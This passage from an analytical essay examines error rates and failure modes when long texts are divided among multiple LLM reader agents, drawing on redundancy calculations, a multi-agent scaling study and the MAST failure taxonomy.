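With 20 readers, the probability of a fully correct set falls to 36%. For ten readers to produce a fully correct set 95% of the time, each would have to be right about 99.5% of the time.

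Some questions depend on only some parts of the text. If only the pages with the snow and the alibi matter, the group needs just two correct reports, and it gets both 90% of the time. This assumes that the other eight readers report finding nothing instead of inventing answers.

Assuming that the readers' errors are independent is pessimistic here. If readers tend to fail on the same documents, their errors fall in fewer documents and more sets are fully correct. If all ten are always right or wrong together, the set is correct 95% of the time. With voting, by contrast, shared errors remove most of the benefit of adding agents.

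*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) analyses the same problem with a central checker. If each of n readers makes an error with probability p, and the checker catches a share d of the errors, the chance that at least one error survives is

1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

Without a checker, ten readers that each have a 5% error rate produce at least one error 40% of the time. A checker that catches and corrects 80% of errors reduces this to just under 10%. But a manager that sees only the reports may not catch many, since a false report can be consistent with all the others.

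A second reader for each part gives the manager something to compare. With independent errors, the two readers of a part are both right 90.25% of the time, exactly one is right 9.5% of the time, and both are wrong 0.25% of the time. Over ten parts, this gives three possible outcomes:

- In 36% of documents, all 20 reports are correct.
- In 62%, at least one pair disagrees because one reader is wrong, and no pair is wrong together.
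- In 2.5%, at least one pair is wrong together, and the error goes unnoticed if both readers made the same mistake.

The second reader detects most errors but doesn't show which report is right. A third reader could settle each disagreement. On average, about one part in ten would need a third reading. All ten final reports would then be correct about 93% of the time, up from 60%. For the 100,000-word novel, the readers would process about 280,000 tokens instead of 134,000, still far fewer than the 670,000 that five agents process in shared reading.

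These benefits depend on the two readers making different mistakes. Suppose that on half of the parts, two copies of a model always give the same report, right or wrong, and that on the other half their errors are independent. The chance that both readers of at least one part are wrong then rises from 2.5% to 23%. Li and Hai found a median error correlation of 1.00 between repeated samples from one model, so a second copy may add little. Using a different model, or joining the part to a different neighbouring part, would make the second reader more likely to notice what the first missed.

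*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) applies the same idea to tasks in general, using redundant agents and a consensus on each small step. But a consensus check can only compare the reports it receives. If both readers leave out the snow because neither knows about the alibi, their reports match and the check doesn't detect the omission.

### How errors grow under different structures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared groups with single agents on tasks that require a series of actions, such as browsing the web or fixing software. They tested nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, in 260 combinations of model, task and structure. Single agents and groups had similar computing budgets. The groups had four structures:

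- **Independent:** agents work separately, and the software joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** a lead agent assigns work and checks the results.
- **Decentralised:** agents exchange messages directly with one another.
- **Hybrid:** a lead agent directs the work, but the others can also exchange some messages.

Groups did about as well as single agents on average, but the results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, the mean success rate rose from 34.9% for a single agent to 63.1% for groups with a lead agent. The lead could assign regulatory news to one agent, company filings to another and the effect on operations to a third, then combine their findings. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, every group did worse than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. To build a wall, one group assigned separate agents to look up the recipe and check the inventory, although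 a single agent could do the whole job in three steps.

A group does well when its members can work on separate pieces, and badly when each step depends on the one before. Xu and colleagues found a similar contrast between looking up numbers and identifying a masked character. Of the six tasks, web browsing was the closest to reading long documents, because the agents had to find information across many pages. On that task, decentralised groups did 9.2% better than a single agent, groups with a lead agent did about the same, and groups whose agents worked independently did 35% worse.

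Kim and colleagues also report that independent groups amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised groups. The paper's introduction describes these figures as mistakes cascading to the final output, but the paper defines them as estimates of the extra computing work that coordination failures cause. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* nevertheless cites both figures beside a theorem about the probability of failure.

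They can't be ratios of failure rates. On the four benchmarks with full cost data, single agents failed 53.4% of the time, so even a group that always failed would have a failure rate only 1.9 times as high. Independent groups failed 63.0% of the time, which is 1.18 times as often. Kim and colleagues put this ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3 across structures. The 17.2 figure also did not significantly help predict performance once they accounted for other measures of coordination.

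Checking the work took many extra tokens. Compared with a single agent, independent groups used 58% more tokens, decentralised groups 263%, centralised groups 285% and hybrid groups 515%. Groups also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. If the same holds for long documents, dividing the text should become less useful as single models improve. But the statistical model behind that threshold explains only about 37% of the variation in performance on held-out data, so the 45% figure is approximate.

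### Failures in working systems

Logs of complete runs, called traces, can reveal problems that researchers did not think to include in controlled tests. Cemri and colleagues introduced one large collection, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), MAST sorts 1,642 traces from seven software frameworks into 14 failure modes, with a language model assigning the labels.

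The failure modes fall into three categories. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives their shares as 41.77% for badly specified tasks and roles, 36.94% for poor coordination between agents and 21.30% for inadequate checking. These figures come from just over 200 traces and have changed between versions of the taxonomy. For that reason, *Maat* (2026) leaves out the frequencies of individual modes.

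Three of the modes concern lost context or messages that had no effect. The definitions below follow *LumiMAS* (2025), and the rates come from *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026).

| Failure mode | What happens | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts and loses its context | 2.2% |
| Information withholding | An agent fails to share critical data | 0.8% |
| Ignored input | An agent disregards what another agent contributed | 1.9% |

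*Think Locally, Explain Globally* attributes these rates to its own runs, though they may come from the original MAST data. Either way, they are low compared with the 15.7% rate for agents repeating steps without making progress.

The failure rates that Cemri and colleagues found may not apply to systems that divide a text among agents. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that they studied systems whose agents shared a coordinator and a workspace. Some of the failure modes in those systems, including conversation resets and lost conversation history, don't arise when each agent keeps its own context.

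Withheld information is also hard to detect in a trace. If a reader leaves out the stationmaster's remark, its report looks like any other. A labeller would have to reread the page and know about the alibi to recognise the omission. A low rate of recorded omissions could therefore mean either that readers rarely leave out important facts or that labellers miss most of the omissions.

Even accurate labels don't show what caused a failure. An agent may have ignored a message in a run that would have failed anyway, or repeated a step because it had lost an earlier instruction. Cemri and colleagues report that labellers agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect), but this shows only that people apply the labels consistently. To test whether an ignored message caused a wrong answer, researchers could rerun the trace from that point, make the agent take the message into account, and see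 whether the answer changes. To test the effect of length, they would have to run the same system on shorter and longer versions of the same document.

Cemri and colleagues also conclude more broadly, as quoted in *The Six Sigma Agent*, that better base models will not be enough to fix the full range of failures, and that good organisation is also necessary. That may be true, but again, a count of past failures can't show which ones would remain with better models. Testing the claim requires running the same systems with those models.

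According to Kim and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 account of its multi-agent research system reported that agents used 15 times more tokens. The extra tokens could reflect useful reading, duplicated work or long exchanges between agents, so the figure alone doesn't show whether dividing the work made the answers more reliable.

Guidance for developers is still at an early stage. An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing agents, one of which is multi-agent stability, but the guidance says that practices for multi-agent systems are less mature than those for some of the other principles. It warns that a single fault can spread from agent to agent, and describes measures such as limiting how many agents run at once and keeping their contexts separate. When a text is divided among agents, keeping their contexts separate also stops them from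 checking one another's reports.
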